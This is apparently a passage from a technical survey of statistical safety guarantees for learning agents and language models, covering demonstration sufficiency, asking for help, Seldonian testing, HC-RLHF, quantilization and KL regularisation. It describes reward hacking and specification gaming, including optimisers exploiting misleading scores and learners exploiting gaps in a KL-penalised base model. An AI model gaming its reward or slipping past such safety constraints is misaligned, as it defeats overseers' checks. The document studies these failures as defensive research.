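The same stopping rule works when the person chooses the demonstrations. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022) call a set of demonstrations sufficient when the robot's policy has a loss of at most ε with posterior probability at least α. The robot updates its posterior after each demonstration, bounds the α-VaR of its loss, and tells the person when to stop.

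A user needs some way to choose ε. Brown and colleagues suggest dividing the loss by the best possible return, so that ε becomes a percentage. This fails when returns are negative. Under the pessimistic rewards in the two-route example, the best return is −4 and the shortcut loses 38, so the normalised loss is −9.5, which passes any positive threshold. Trinh and colleagues use a better scale:

normalised loss = (best return − policy's return) / (best return − random policy's return)

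The normalised loss is 0 for the best policy and 1 for one that acts at random, but it doesn't reflect the absolute size of the loss. A random policy in the two-route example takes each route half the time. Under the pessimistic rewards, the shortcut loses 38 and the random policy loses 19, so the shortcut's normalised loss is 2. Under the other rewards, the detour loses 2 and the random policy loses 1, which also gives a normalised loss of 2. A threshold on this scale would therefore treat a loss of 38 and a loss of 2 as equally bad.

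Trinh and colleagues compared their VaR rule with two simpler ones in a grid world, a driving task, a lunar landing game and a task where a robot steers around lava. The first stops when the policy has not changed for several demonstrations. The second holds back some demonstrations and stops when the policy reproduces all of them. In the grid world and the driving task, the VaR rule almost always stopped at the right time and needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the second rule; the first rule needed slightly fewer than the VaR rule but was much less accurate, since a policy can stop changing because successive demonstrations repeat the same information.

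They also calculated how many demonstrations the older Hoeffding-style guarantees would require in grid worlds. For a normalised loss of 0.5, Abbeel and Ng's bound requires about 65,000 and Syed and Schapire's about 146,000. For a loss of 0.1, they require 1.6 million and 3.7 million. In a 5×5 grid with four features, the VaR bound came close to zero after five or six demonstrations.

For safety, the most serious error is stopping while the loss is still above ε. The rate of this error stayed below 5% until the researchers made about a fifth of the demonstrations suboptimal. Letting the robot choose the states, as ActiveVaR does, reduced the number it needed by about 13%.

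Eleven people then taught a simulated robot without knowing which stopping rule it used. With ε = 0.3, the VaR rule needed demonstrations in 22% of the states in the grid world and 25% in the driving task, while the other rules needed 45% to 69%. This was over 60% fewer demonstrations than in the simulations, probably because people picked more informative examples than a random simulator. On average, 14% of their demonstrations were suboptimal in the grid world and 8% in the driving task. Participants rated the VaR rule's policies slightly higher than those from the other rules, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study measured ratings and the number of demonstrations, so it does not show how often the loss stayed within 0.3 for real people.

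### Avoiding irreversible harm by asking

With ActiveVaR, the robot queries the demonstrator before it starts work, about states it can simulate. In use, it also meets situations that nobody simulated, and some mistakes cannot be undone. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that has no reward posterior but can ask a demonstrator, called a mentor, what to do at any step. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent never observes this probability. The product of these probabilities is the chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

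The method aims to keep the agent's chance of survival close to the mentor's while asking for help less and less often. The probability is over what happens as the agent runs, so the guarantee limits how often a run ends in disaster, unlike a bound on policy loss. The agent's safety still depends on the mentor's, because an agent that closely follows a reckless mentor is also reckless.

To learn anything from earlier answers, the agent needs similar situations to call for similar actions. The assumption, called local generalisation, is that following the mentor's advice for situation x′ in situation x costs little safety if the two are close:

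| safety of the mentor's action for x − safety of the mentor's action for x′ | ≤ L · distance(x, x′)

Both safety values are for situation x, and L is a constant. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the assumption with spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, the description of the situation has to place the two spots far apart for the assumption to hold.

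Plaut and colleagues prove that local generalisation alone is not enough. Without further assumptions, an agent whose share of steps spent asking for help falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections and lets the safe action differ from one section to the next, so the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps, L = 1 and only 100 questions. The agent has to guess in at least 99% of the sections and guesses wrong in about half of them. Each wrong action carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but about half a million of them reduce the chance of avoiding a catastrophe to about four in a million.

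The agent therefore also needs to know that the mentor's policy belongs to a sufficiently simple class. The usual measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible assignment of two actions. For example, the class of policies that switch from one action to another at a single threshold has a VC dimension of 1. A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations do not cluster too tightly. If an adversary chooses each situation freely, the theorem requires the class to have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter measure.

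Under these assumptions, the algorithm predicts the mentor's action from earlier answers and occasionally asks for help at random to improve its predictions, which keeps the number of mistakes low. Before following a prediction, it finds the most similar situation in which the mentor gave that answer, and asks for help if the two situations are too different. This limits the harm from any single mistake, because local generalisation means an action that was right in a similar situation is almost as safe as the mentor's, even if it is wrong in the current one.

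The 2024 theorem covers only the avoidance of catastrophe, and Plaut and colleagues left open whether an agent could also earn a high reward when its actions permanently change its situation. The 2025 paper shows that it can. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same start, so an agent that gets stuck in a bad state keeps falling behind. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, an early mistake can reduce later reward by at most about T. The expected shortfall is therefore at most T + 1 times the agent's expected total loss of safety compared with the mentor. By the theorem, that loss shrinks toward zero as T grows, so the average shortfall per step also goes to zero.

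How often the agent must ask depends heavily on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Up to constants and logarithms, the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) in the 2024 result and as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) in the 2025 one. The limits on the safety shortfall are proportional to T^(−1/(2n+1)) and T^(−1/(2n+2)). For a million steps, these powers of T alone are:

| Dimensions | Questions (2024) | Safety shortfall (2024) | Questions (2025) | Safety shortfall (2025) |
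|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 32,000 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 250,000 | 0.06 | 100,000 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 0.52 | 530,000 | 0.53 |

The theorems leave the constants unspecified, so these figures show how the bounds grow and do not predict what a particular robot would need. In ten dimensions, the 2025 rate falls to one question in ten steps only after about 10²² steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" when n is large and that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest that starting with recorded demonstrations could greatly reduce the number of questions. The algorithm also needs exact distances between situations, which amounts to needing a perfect detector of unfamiliar ones, and no such detector exists.

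### When answers are expensive or come too late

Every method in this section uses a person's time. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes asking for whole trajectories, whereas most earlier methods asked about isolated states. The method chooses the starting point whose trajectory should reveal the most about the reward. A single request yields many actions, but the demonstrator has to perform more of the task. Some questions also take physical work. In the table-setting task, a person would have had to rearrange the objects for every question, which is one reason the researchers simulated the demonstrations.

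Another drawback of asking during deployment is that someone has to be ready to answer. The theorems assume that the mentor replies before the agent acts. A doctor supervising a surgical robot may be able to reply in time, but a backup driver may have less than a second. The conservative Bayesian imitator, covered in a later section, has the same problem because it also asks for help when uncertain.

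*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that cannot ask for help. At each step, the agent can follow an existing policy or abstain. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0, while following the policy gives a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily low. The policy works well in familiar situations, and its reward can change only gradually as situations become less familiar.

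They prove that caution is necessary. If extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough to make the average distance from the familiar infinite, an agent that always acts on its first step can have an infinite expected loss. But caution cannot help if every situation is very unfamiliar. The agent then either risks a disaster or abstains every time and may miss a reward it could have earned safely. It also cannot learn by abstaining, since it never sees what would have happened if it had acted.

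Between these extremes, their algorithm acts only within a trusted region around familiar situations, and stops acting in parts of that region where the evidence shows that acting does harm. If situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, the algorithm's average loss per step relative to the best choices goes to zero, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

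All of this works only if abstaining is safe. A hospital robot can wait for a nurse before lifting a patient, but if it becomes uncertain with the patient already in the air, doing nothing may be as dangerous as continuing.

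## Training a policy, then testing it on held-out data

An agent that is unsure about one step can ask for help or abstain. An engineer can apply the same caution to a whole policy by training it with any method, testing it on data not used in training, and deploying it only if it passes. The guarantee comes from the test, so the training method does not need its own guarantee.

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents a reinforcement learning algorithm based on this idea. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) extends it to other kinds of machine learning and calls such algorithms Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels.

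### Split, train, test

The user chooses a function g that measures undesirable behaviour and is positive when a policy is unsafe. The user also chooses δ, the permitted chance of failure. A Seldonian algorithm must then satisfy

Pr[ g(π̂(D)) ≤ 0 ] ≥ 1 − δ

where π̂(D) is the policy it learns from the data D. The usual design has four steps:

1. Split D into two parts, D₁ and D₂.
2. Train a candidate policy on D₁.
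3. Use D₂ to compute an upper bound U on the candidate's g that holds with probability at least 1−δ.
4. Return the candidate if U ≤ 0. Otherwise return "no solution found".

D₂ is independent of D₁ and therefore of the candidate, so U is below the candidate's true g with probability at most δ. The algorithm returns an unsafe policy only if g is positive and U is not, in which case U is below g. Hence the algorithm returns an unsafe policy with probability at most δ.

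The probability is over the draw of the data. Setting g to the policy loss minus ε gives the learning task from the first section. An engineer cannot measure the loss without knowing the reward, but the user only needs to recognise undesirable behaviour when it happens. For example, a nurse could mark each test lift as acceptable or not, and g could be the share of unacceptable lifts minus 5%.

The search in step 2 can compare a billion policies on D₁ without weakening the guarantee, because only one of them is tested on the held-out data. This avoids the problem of multiple comparisons. Thomas and colleagues considered instead requiring the data to give 95% confidence that the chosen policy is safe. They rejected this because bounding each policy separately would bring the problem back, although using a correct Bayesian posterior would not.

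The proof counts "no solution found" as safe. This is reasonable only if the engineer has a trusted policy to fall back on. An algorithm that never returns a policy also meets the definition, so a useful test must pass safe policies often. Suppose an engineer tolerates a failure rate of 5% and sets δ to 0.05:

| Test | Chance of passing at a 5% failure rate | Chance of passing at a 1% failure rate |
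|---|---|---|
| 59 runs, no failures allowed | 4.8% | 55% |
| 124 runs, two failures allowed | 5.0% | 87% |

Both tests wrongly pass a policy at the limit about equally often, but the longer one is much less likely to reject a good policy. Data used for testing can't improve the candidate, so the engineer has to divide the available data between training and testing. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh used a fifth of their data for training and the rest for testing.

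The training step can also use D₁ to predict the bound a candidate would get on D₂, and search for the best policy predicted to pass the test. In the 2019 algorithms, this prediction doubles the usual margin for sampling error, because a policy that scores well on its own training data usually does worse on new data. If the prediction is wrong, the algorithm may return no policy, but the guarantee still holds.

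### Testing with another policy's recordings

To test a candidate on a robot, someone normally has to run it before knowing whether it is safe. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh avoid this by using recordings of the policy already in use. They multiply the return of each recorded run by an importance weight, the probability that the new policy would have taken the recorded actions divided by the probability that the old one would:

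weight = Π_t π_new(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t)

If the old policy sometimes takes every action that the new one might take, the average weighted return equals the new policy's expected return.

The estimate can vary a lot. Suppose the old policy tosses a fair coin between left and right at each of ten steps, and the new policy goes left 90% of the time. A recording with ten left turns has a weight of 1.8¹⁰, or 357. On average, only one recording in 1,024 has ten left turns, but these recordings contribute 35% of the average weight. A set of 100 recordings has a 91% chance of containing none of them. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, so missing these recordings makes the new policy look worse than it is. If an engineer applied the weights to a measure of harm instead, missing them could make the policy look less harmful than it is.

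To use this method for imitation learning, someone must score the recorded demonstrations, and computing the importance weights requires the demonstrator's action probabilities. An engineer can read these probabilities directly from a program, but would have to estimate them for a human demonstrator such as a nurse, and errors in those estimates multiply over the steps.

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh compared three ways to turn the weighted returns into a lower bound. A concentration inequality is very cautious because it assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. Student's t-test assumes that the sample average is normally distributed. The bootstrap estimates how the average varies by repeatedly resampling the data. They tried all three on samples from a skewed distribution, with a permitted error rate of 5%. In 100,000 trials at each sample size, the inequality's bound was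 never wrong. The t-test's error rate started below 5% and approached it as the samples grew, while the bootstrap's stayed near 5%.

More cautious methods need more data. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the algorithm could improve the policy with 900 recorded runs when it used the inequality. This fell to 400 when it also used cross-validation to decide how far the candidate could move from the original policy. Across all the tests, the algorithm could sometimes improve the policy with as few as 50 runs when it used the bootstrap.

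*High Confidence Policy Improvement* also describes Daedalus, a version that repeats the whole process. It puts each successful policy into use, records new runs and trains another candidate. Each round has a chance δ of accepting an unsafe policy. The paper gave the total chance over k rounds as no more than 2δ, which Thomas (2017) corrected to kδ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. With δ = 0.05, this limit reaches 100% after 20 rounds, so an engineer who plans many rounds needs a smaller δ for each.

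In practice, Daedalus made far fewer errors than the limit allows. It wrongly accepted none of the policies it tested in a small grid world or a digital marketing task, and fewer than 0.6% of those it tested in Mountain Car. These results come from a variant that keeps old test recordings for later tests. The proof requires test recordings to be independent of the candidate policy, but the old ones no longer are after the first change of policy, because they influence which policy collects the next training data. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh judged this influence to be small and preferred to have more test data.

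Thomas and colleagues used a detailed simulation of human metabolism to learn how much insulin a person with type 1 diabetes should inject before a meal. They defined a policy as unsafe if it made low blood sugar more common than the original policy did. An ordinary algorithm often returned unsafe policies, even though its reward included a penalty for low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm, which includes the test, never returned an unsafe policy in 200 trials. With little data, it often kept the original policy, but it could find safe improvements with one to five months of data.

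### The share of returned policies that are unsafe

The probability in the guarantee is taken over all runs of the algorithm, including those that return nothing. An engineer whose policy has passed needs a different probability, which is how likely that policy is to be unsafe.

Suppose engineers train 100 candidates, each on its own data, with δ = 0.05. Of these, 90 are unsafe and pass the test 5% of the time, and 10 are safe and pass 80% of the time. On average, the results are:

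| | Candidates | Returned |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 90 | 4.5 |
| Safe | 10 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 12.5 |

The algorithm returns an unsafe policy in 4.5% of cases, which is within the guarantee. But it returns a policy in 12.5% of cases, so 36% of the policies it returns are unsafe. If every candidate were unsafe, every returned policy would be unsafe, and the guarantee would still hold.

An engineer can limit this share without knowing which candidates are safe:

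share of returned policies that are unsafe ≤ δ / share of candidates that pass

In the example, the limit is 0.05 / 0.125, or 40%. If 90% of candidates passed, it would be 5.6%. A low pass rate is therefore a reason to distrust the few policies that pass. The engineer can improve the training method so that more candidates are safe, or choose a smaller δ. With a smaller δ, the test needs more data to pass safe policies as often.

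The limit requires an estimate of the pass rate, which takes many attempts at similar tasks. Someone who trains a single policy doesn't have those attempts and must judge how often the training method produces safe policies. A Bayesian would express this judgement as a prior. The Seldonian guarantee doesn't need a prior, but without one we cannot calculate the probability that a particular returned policy is unsafe.

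### Applying the design to language models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the Seldonian design to language models that learn from human preferences. Its method, HC-RLHF, builds on Safe RLHF (Dai and colleagues, 2023), in which people compare answers separately for helpfulness and harm. The comparisons train a reward model that scores helpfulness and a cost model that scores harm. Safe RLHF then trains the language model to maximise the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below zero, but it gives no probability that the finished model meets this limit.

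HC-RLHF adds a safety test. The candidate answers prompts that its training did not use, and the cost model scores the answers. The candidate passes if

average cost + t · s/√n ≤ 0

where s is the standard deviation of the costs, n is the number of answers, and t is the relevant quantile of Student's t-distribution, about 1.28 for δ = 0.1 and a large sample. With 4,000 answers, the average must be at least 0.02 standard deviations below zero.

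A candidate whose true average cost is exactly zero would pass only about 10% of the time. Chittepu and colleagues therefore train with a stricter limit than the test requires:

average cost + K · s ≤ τ, where K = 4t/√B + 2t/√n

Here τ is the user's threshold, normally zero, and B is the number of samples in each training step. The first term allows for noise in a small batch, and the second allows for the later test. The values 4 and 2 worked well in the experiments. If B counts all 128 answers that the four processors generate at each step, K is about 0.5. Training aims for an average cost half a standard deviation below the threshold, which is about 25 times the margin that the test requires. A candidate that achieves this on new prompts is almost certain to pass.

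They trained three models with between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters: Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, then compared their answers with those of models trained by Safe RLHF:

| Model and criterion | HC-RLHF wins | Ties | Safe RLHF wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B, overall | 28% | 55% | 17% |
| Llama3.2-3B, helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Llama3.2-3B, harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
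| Qwen2.5-3B, overall | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |

HC-RLHF did better in every comparison, and Chittepu and colleagues report a similar trend for the smallest model. The helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons used only 100 prompts each. If two models were equally harmless, a gap as wide as 46 to 29 would appear about 6% of the time. The win rates don't measure how well the safety test works, because the test accepts or rejects a model without changing it. So any improvement comes from the stricter limit in training or from other differences between the two training procedures.

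To check the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues repeated the process 30 times with the smallest model and δ = 0.1. They resampled a training set of 1,000 prompts for each trial and scored the results on a large separate set. HC-RLHF returned no unsafe model in any trial. If the trials are treated as independent, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 9.5%, just below the permitted 10%.

All 30 candidates passed the safety test, and all were safe by the cost model's scores, so skipping the test would have produced the same models. The experiment suggests that the stricter training limit works, but it does not show that the test catches unsafe candidates. A better check would include candidates with an average cost slightly above zero and count how many pass.

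In another experiment, they trained Llama3.2-3B with five thresholds from 0 down to −12. The HC-RLHF model met all five. The Safe RLHF model met 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12. With one training run per threshold, this again supports the stricter training limit but gives no failure rate. (The printed algorithm compares the test bound with zero whatever the threshold is, so for a threshold of −9 one must first subtract −9 from each cost.)

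The theorem behind HC-RLHF assumes that the sample average is normally distributed. This is usually a good approximation with 4,000 answers, but it can fail badly if the harm is rare and severe. Suppose one answer in 10,000 has a cost of 20,000 and the rest have a cost of −1. The true average is about +1, so the model is unsafe. But there is a 67% chance that the 4,000 test answers include none of the harmful ones, in which case the measured costs do not vary and the model passes. Hoeffding's inequality is valid here if the engineer knows the possible range of costs, but it would add a margin of 339, so no model could pass.

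Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if it relies on a reasonable but false assumption, such as exact normality. They warn researchers not to claim the full guarantee by adding that assumption to the theorem. By this standard HC-RLHF is quasi-Seldonian, although Chittepu and colleagues show how to use Hoeffding's inequality instead.

### What zero cost means

The test compares the average cost with zero, but the comparisons that train the cost model do not determine where zero is. The probability that people judge answer A more harmful than answer B depends only on the difference between their costs:

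P(A is more harmful than B) = σ( C(x, A) − C(x, B) )

where x is the prompt and σ is the logistic function. If one adds 3 to every cost, every difference stays the same, and so does the model's fit to the data. But a candidate with an average cost of −1 now has an average of +2 and fails. The comparisons are always between answers to the same prompt, so one could even add a different number for each prompt without changing any of the predicted judgements.

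Safe RLHF reduces this problem by also having people label each answer as harmful or harmless. Additional terms in the training objective push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless ones below it. Chittepu and colleagues leave these terms out and train the cost model on comparisons alone, so the zero point of their costs may depend on details such as the network's starting weights. For the same reason, the thresholds from −4 to −12 have no fixed meaning, and "average cost at most zero" is not a standard that a user could choose in advance.

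Two natural repairs are to bring back absolute judgements of harm and to compare the candidate with a trusted model. In the second case, g would be the candidate's average cost minus the trusted model's average cost on the same prompts. Any number added to both models' costs cancels, even if it differs from prompt to prompt. The diabetes simulation used such a relative limit, which guarantees only that the new policy is no worse than the old one. If the old policy is unsafe, the new one may be too.

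Fixing the zero point does not correct the cost model's other errors. The average harm of a candidate's answers is

average cost score + average error of the cost model on those answers

and the test bounds only the first term. Training favours answers that the cost model underrates, as with any over-optimised reward model, so the error is likely to be larger on the candidate's answers than on the original comparisons. New prompts do not expose this error, because the same cost model scores the answers in training, in the test and in the final check of the failure rate.

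People could judge the test answers instead. To show with 90% confidence that fewer than 1% of answers are harmful, they would have to read 230 answers and find none harmful. To show that fewer than one in 10,000 are harmful, they would need about 23,000 answers, all harmless. An engineer could also combine a small number of human judgements with many cost scores, using the correction that Badithela and colleagues developed for robot simulators. The engineer would use the human judgements to estimate the second term in the sum above.

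### An average can hide frequent harm

A limit on average cost does not limit how often a language model gives harmful answers, even if the cost model is perfect. If 10% of answers have a cost of +8 and the rest have a cost of −1, the average is −0.1 and the language model can pass. Chittepu and colleagues scored answers from HC-RLHF. The average cost was within the limit, but the cost model classified 1% to 3% of the answers as harmful, depending on the language model and the subset of answers.

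In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) make this objection to methods that control average safety. They study a related problem, in which a safe language model loses some of its safe behaviour when a developer retrains it for a new task. Their method limits the share of safety examples on which the retrained model does worse than the original by more than a set amount.

Counting the examples that worsen by more than the limit gives a 0-or-1 function, which has no useful gradient, so the method replaces the count with a ramp that is never below it. In the main setting, the limit is 0.1, and an example counts as 0 if it has not worsened, 1 if it has worsened by 0.1, and 5 if it has worsened by 0.5. The average must stay at or below 0.05, which ensures that at most 5% of the examples exceed the limit. At each step, the method makes the smallest change to the ordinary training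 update that keeps the model within this constraint. Random batches can still push the model over, so the researchers suggest an extra safety margin.

The method was tested on three models and three tasks, using training data in which half the examples were harmful. It reportedly did better than the existing defences it was compared with. But the 5% limit applies to the safety examples used in training, and the algorithm returns the final model without a separate statistical test. That model could serve as a candidate in the Seldonian design.

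The Seldonian test can handle this stricter goal without new theory. The user defines g as the share of harmful answers minus 1%, and the engineer replaces the t-test with the binomial calculation used for robot runs. With 4,000 answers and δ = 0.1, a candidate passes if at most 31 are harmful. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), from the laboratory that developed HC-RLHF, cites a follow-up by Chittepu and colleagues, *Safe RLHF beyond expectation*. The follow-up uses a condition called stochastic dominance to control more of the cost distribution than just its average.

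### When the prompts change

The guarantee also requires that users send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test, in the same proportions. Suppose 1% of test prompts ask for something dangerous and the model complies with half of them, so 0.5% of its answers are harmful. If attackers discover this and dangerous requests rise to 20% of the total, the share of harmful answers rises to 10%, even though the model has not changed and the test result was correct for the original prompts.

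Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that language drifts and that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection. Retesting on recent prompts would help with gradual drift, although each repetition needs its own share of δ. It would help less with attackers, who can look for weaknesses after every test.

### Guarantees about training instead of the finished policy

Some recent theory offers a different kind of assurance, that training will approach a good policy which meets the constraint. Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study this for a task with a reward for helpfulness and a minimum level b of harmlessness. Their two algorithms, like HC-RLHF's training step, use a multiplier λ as a price on harm:

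maximise over policies, minimise over λ ≥ 0: helpfulness + λ · (harmlessness − b)

If the current policy's harmlessness is below the minimum, λ rises and the next update gives harmlessness more weight; if it is above the minimum, λ falls. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead of adjusting λ during training.

Liu and colleagues don't use learned reward or cost models. They ask people to compare whole interactions and to say whether a single interaction is harmless. The second question locates the boundary between harmless and harmful interactions, which comparisons alone cannot do. They assume that the probability of a "harmless" answer depends in a known way on the interaction's distance from this boundary. With a logistic function, for example, an interaction that 73% of people call harmless is about 1 unit above the boundary.

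Both algorithms provably approach the best policy that satisfies the constraint. The number of updates, the length of the interactions and the number of human judgements needed grow only polynomially with the required precision. This answers the question of whether training will find a good policy, which Seldonian algorithms leave open because their safety test cannot make a bad training method produce a candidate that passes.

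But the proof covers training only under its assumptions, which include a finite set of states, a known link between preferences and rewards, and at least one policy that is clearly harmless enough. A developer who stops training early, or whose evaluators do not behave as the model assumes, may still end up with an unsafe policy. A held-out test would give evidence about that particular policy whether or not those assumptions hold. The two guarantees work well together because a method that converges is more likely to produce safe candidates, which lowers the share of returned policies that are unsafe.

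The Seldonian test gives a yes-or-no answer. Held-out data can also determine how far a policy may depart from a trusted one, as in conformal policy control, which the next section covers.

### Withholding a model without a stated probability

A developer can also test a finished model and withhold it without calculating any probability. For example, a developer might decide not to release a language model that does not reliably stay within the limits the developer set. The outcome resembles "no solution found", and the developer's earlier model stays in use. But the decision alone does not limit the chance that an unsafe model would pass the same tests.

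To calculate such a limit, the developer would have to choose a threshold in advance, define the situations to sample from, and set a rule for what happens after a failure. The rule matters because if the developer keeps retraining the model until it passes the same tests, those tests become training data.

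## Staying close to behaviour known to be safe

During learning, an agent can start from a trusted policy, often the demonstrator's own, and limit how far it departs from that policy. Similarly, a developer who withholds a new model keeps the old one in use because people already know how it behaves. The limit requires a policy that rarely causes harm, but not a reward function.

### How small departures add up

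Suppose that in every situation the learner takes no action more than c times as often as the trusted policy does. The chance that a single decision causes harm then rises at most c-fold. Over a run of T decisions, the environment responds to each action in the same way whichever policy chose it, so its probabilities cancel:

Pr[ run | learner ] / Pr[ run | trusted policy ] = Π_t π_new(a_t | s_t) / π_trusted(a_t | s_t) ≤ c^T

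This is the importance weight from the previous section. Adding up all the harmful runs gives

Pr[ harm | learner ] ≤ c^T · Pr[ harm | trusted policy ]

If the trusted policy causes harm in 0.1% of runs, c is 1.1, and a run has 50 decisions, the limit is about 11.7%. With 100 decisions, the limit is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

The chance of harm can reach 11.7%. Suppose a patient falls only if the robot leans forward at all 50 steps. The trusted policy leans forward 87.1% of the time, so the patient falls in 0.1% of runs. If a learner leans forward 1.1 times as often, or 95.8% of the time, the patient falls in 11.7% of runs. But if the harm comes from a single wrong action that the trusted policy takes once in 50,000 decisions, a learner that takes it 1.1 times as often does so about once in 45,000, and the chance of harm per run rises only from 0.1% to 0.11%.

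An engineer can instead limit the ratio for the whole run to some number C. With C = 10, the chance of harm is at most 1%. Over 50 decisions, the ratio can then grow by an average of only 4.7% per decision.

She also needs evidence that the trusted policy is safe. If it completes 2,995 runs without harm, she can conclude with 95% confidence that it causes harm in less than 0.1% of runs, and so that any learner with C = 10 causes harm in less than 1%. Testing a learner directly would take only 299 harmless runs to support the same conclusion. But the trusted policy's record may already exist, and the resulting bound applies to every policy within the limit, so she can search among them without introducing a selection effect.

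### Choosing from the best of the demonstrated behaviour

Quantilization, a method proposed by Jessica Taylor, builds this limit into how the agent chooses. The agent ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by a score and picks at random from the top share q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. With q = 0.1, an action in the top tenth becomes ten times as likely, and all other actions are ruled out. *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, explains that the expected cost is then at most 10 times that of the trusted distribution.

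In the earlier example of 1,000 lifts, the bad lift has the highest score. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the 100 highest-scoring lifts, so it chooses the bad one 1% of the time.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out when this protection holds. He writes the true value of an action as U + I, where U is the score and I is the part of the value that the score leaves out. If I is never positive, and its average over the demonstrations is at least −k, then

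average true value ≥ average score of the quantilizer − k/q

This is the earlier limit on average reward error, with 1/q in place of C.

The condition on I is important. Suppose half the demonstrated lifts are slow, with a hidden value of +100, and half are fast, with a hidden value of −100. The hidden values average zero, so k is zero. But if the score favours speed, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 chooses only fast lifts and loses 100 every time. Carey proves that when the hidden value has no limit in either direction, only exact imitation of the demonstrations has a guarantee.

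Carey tested quantilization on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In Mountain Car, a hill-climbing task, the score measured only how far right the car was, so an optimiser learned to stay on the right-hand slope instead of finishing. In the second task, a one-legged robot scored points for leaning forward, so the optimiser made it lean until it fell over. The third was a pinball game in which a player can trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely.

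The quantilizers beat the optimiser on the true measure in all three tasks. A quantilizer that used the top 1% of recordings also did much better than plain imitation on the one-legged robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in Mountain Car and pinball. Pinball was the only task that met the condition for the guarantee. Selecting only the top recordings leaves a quantilizer fewer to learn from, and the top tenth of the 380 pinball recordings is only 38.

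MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers also do poorly in repeated games. If an agent with q = 0.1 makes three separate choices, a sequence of three bad actions can become 1,000 times as likely. Carey's agents avoid this in principle by ranking complete recordings, which keeps the factor at 1/q for the whole run.

### When the agent only has a model of the trusted policy

The trusted policy is usually a person's behaviour, so the learner cannot look up its action probabilities and has to estimate them from recordings. Staying close to this estimate does not guarantee that the learner stays close to the person's actual behaviour.

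Suppose a nurse would never leave a bed rail down, and an imitator has watched her on 100 occasions when she could have. If the imitator started with a uniform prior over how often she leaves it down, it estimates a 1/102 chance, or about 1%, that she will do so next time. A learner that may take any action up to ten times as often as the imitator could then leave the rail down almost 10% of the time.

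Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, study this problem for the method that developers use to keep language models close to their original behaviour. This method penalises the KL divergence, which is the average of

log( π_new(a | s) / π_base(a | s) )

over the new policy's own behaviour. For language models, the base policy is a model that learned to predict human text. Because the penalty is an average, it is weaker than a limit on every ratio. A KL limit of 0.37 over a whole run, using natural logarithms, allows an event with a probability of 0.1% under the base policy to become 100 times as likely.

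Cohen and colleagues prove that even if a learner is arbitrarily close to an imitator, and the imitator is arbitrarily close to the trusted policy, the learner can be infinitely far from the trusted policy. This happens when the learner sometimes takes an action that the trusted policy never takes, as with the bed rail.

Their main theorem concerns situations that have never occurred. A Bayesian imitator considers many possible programs for the demonstrator's behaviour and gives shorter programs a higher prior probability. For every program that behaves like the demonstrator, there is another that does the same until some unprecedented event and then maximises reward. No amount of past data can distinguish the two. If the switch adds 20 bits of code, the imitator gives programs of the second kind about a millionth of its belief. A learner can then maximise reward after that event with a total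 KL divergence from the imitator of about 20 bits, however long it runs.

More training data helps very little. It rules out a switch at events that have already happened, but some simple events still have not happened, and the complexity of the simplest of these grows extremely slowly as the data grows. Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model with a KL penalty towards Mixtral-8x7B, a large predictive model. Mixtral tended not to rule out simple behaviours, and the trained model exploited this. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic, and say that current systems are too weak to show the exact failure in the theorem.

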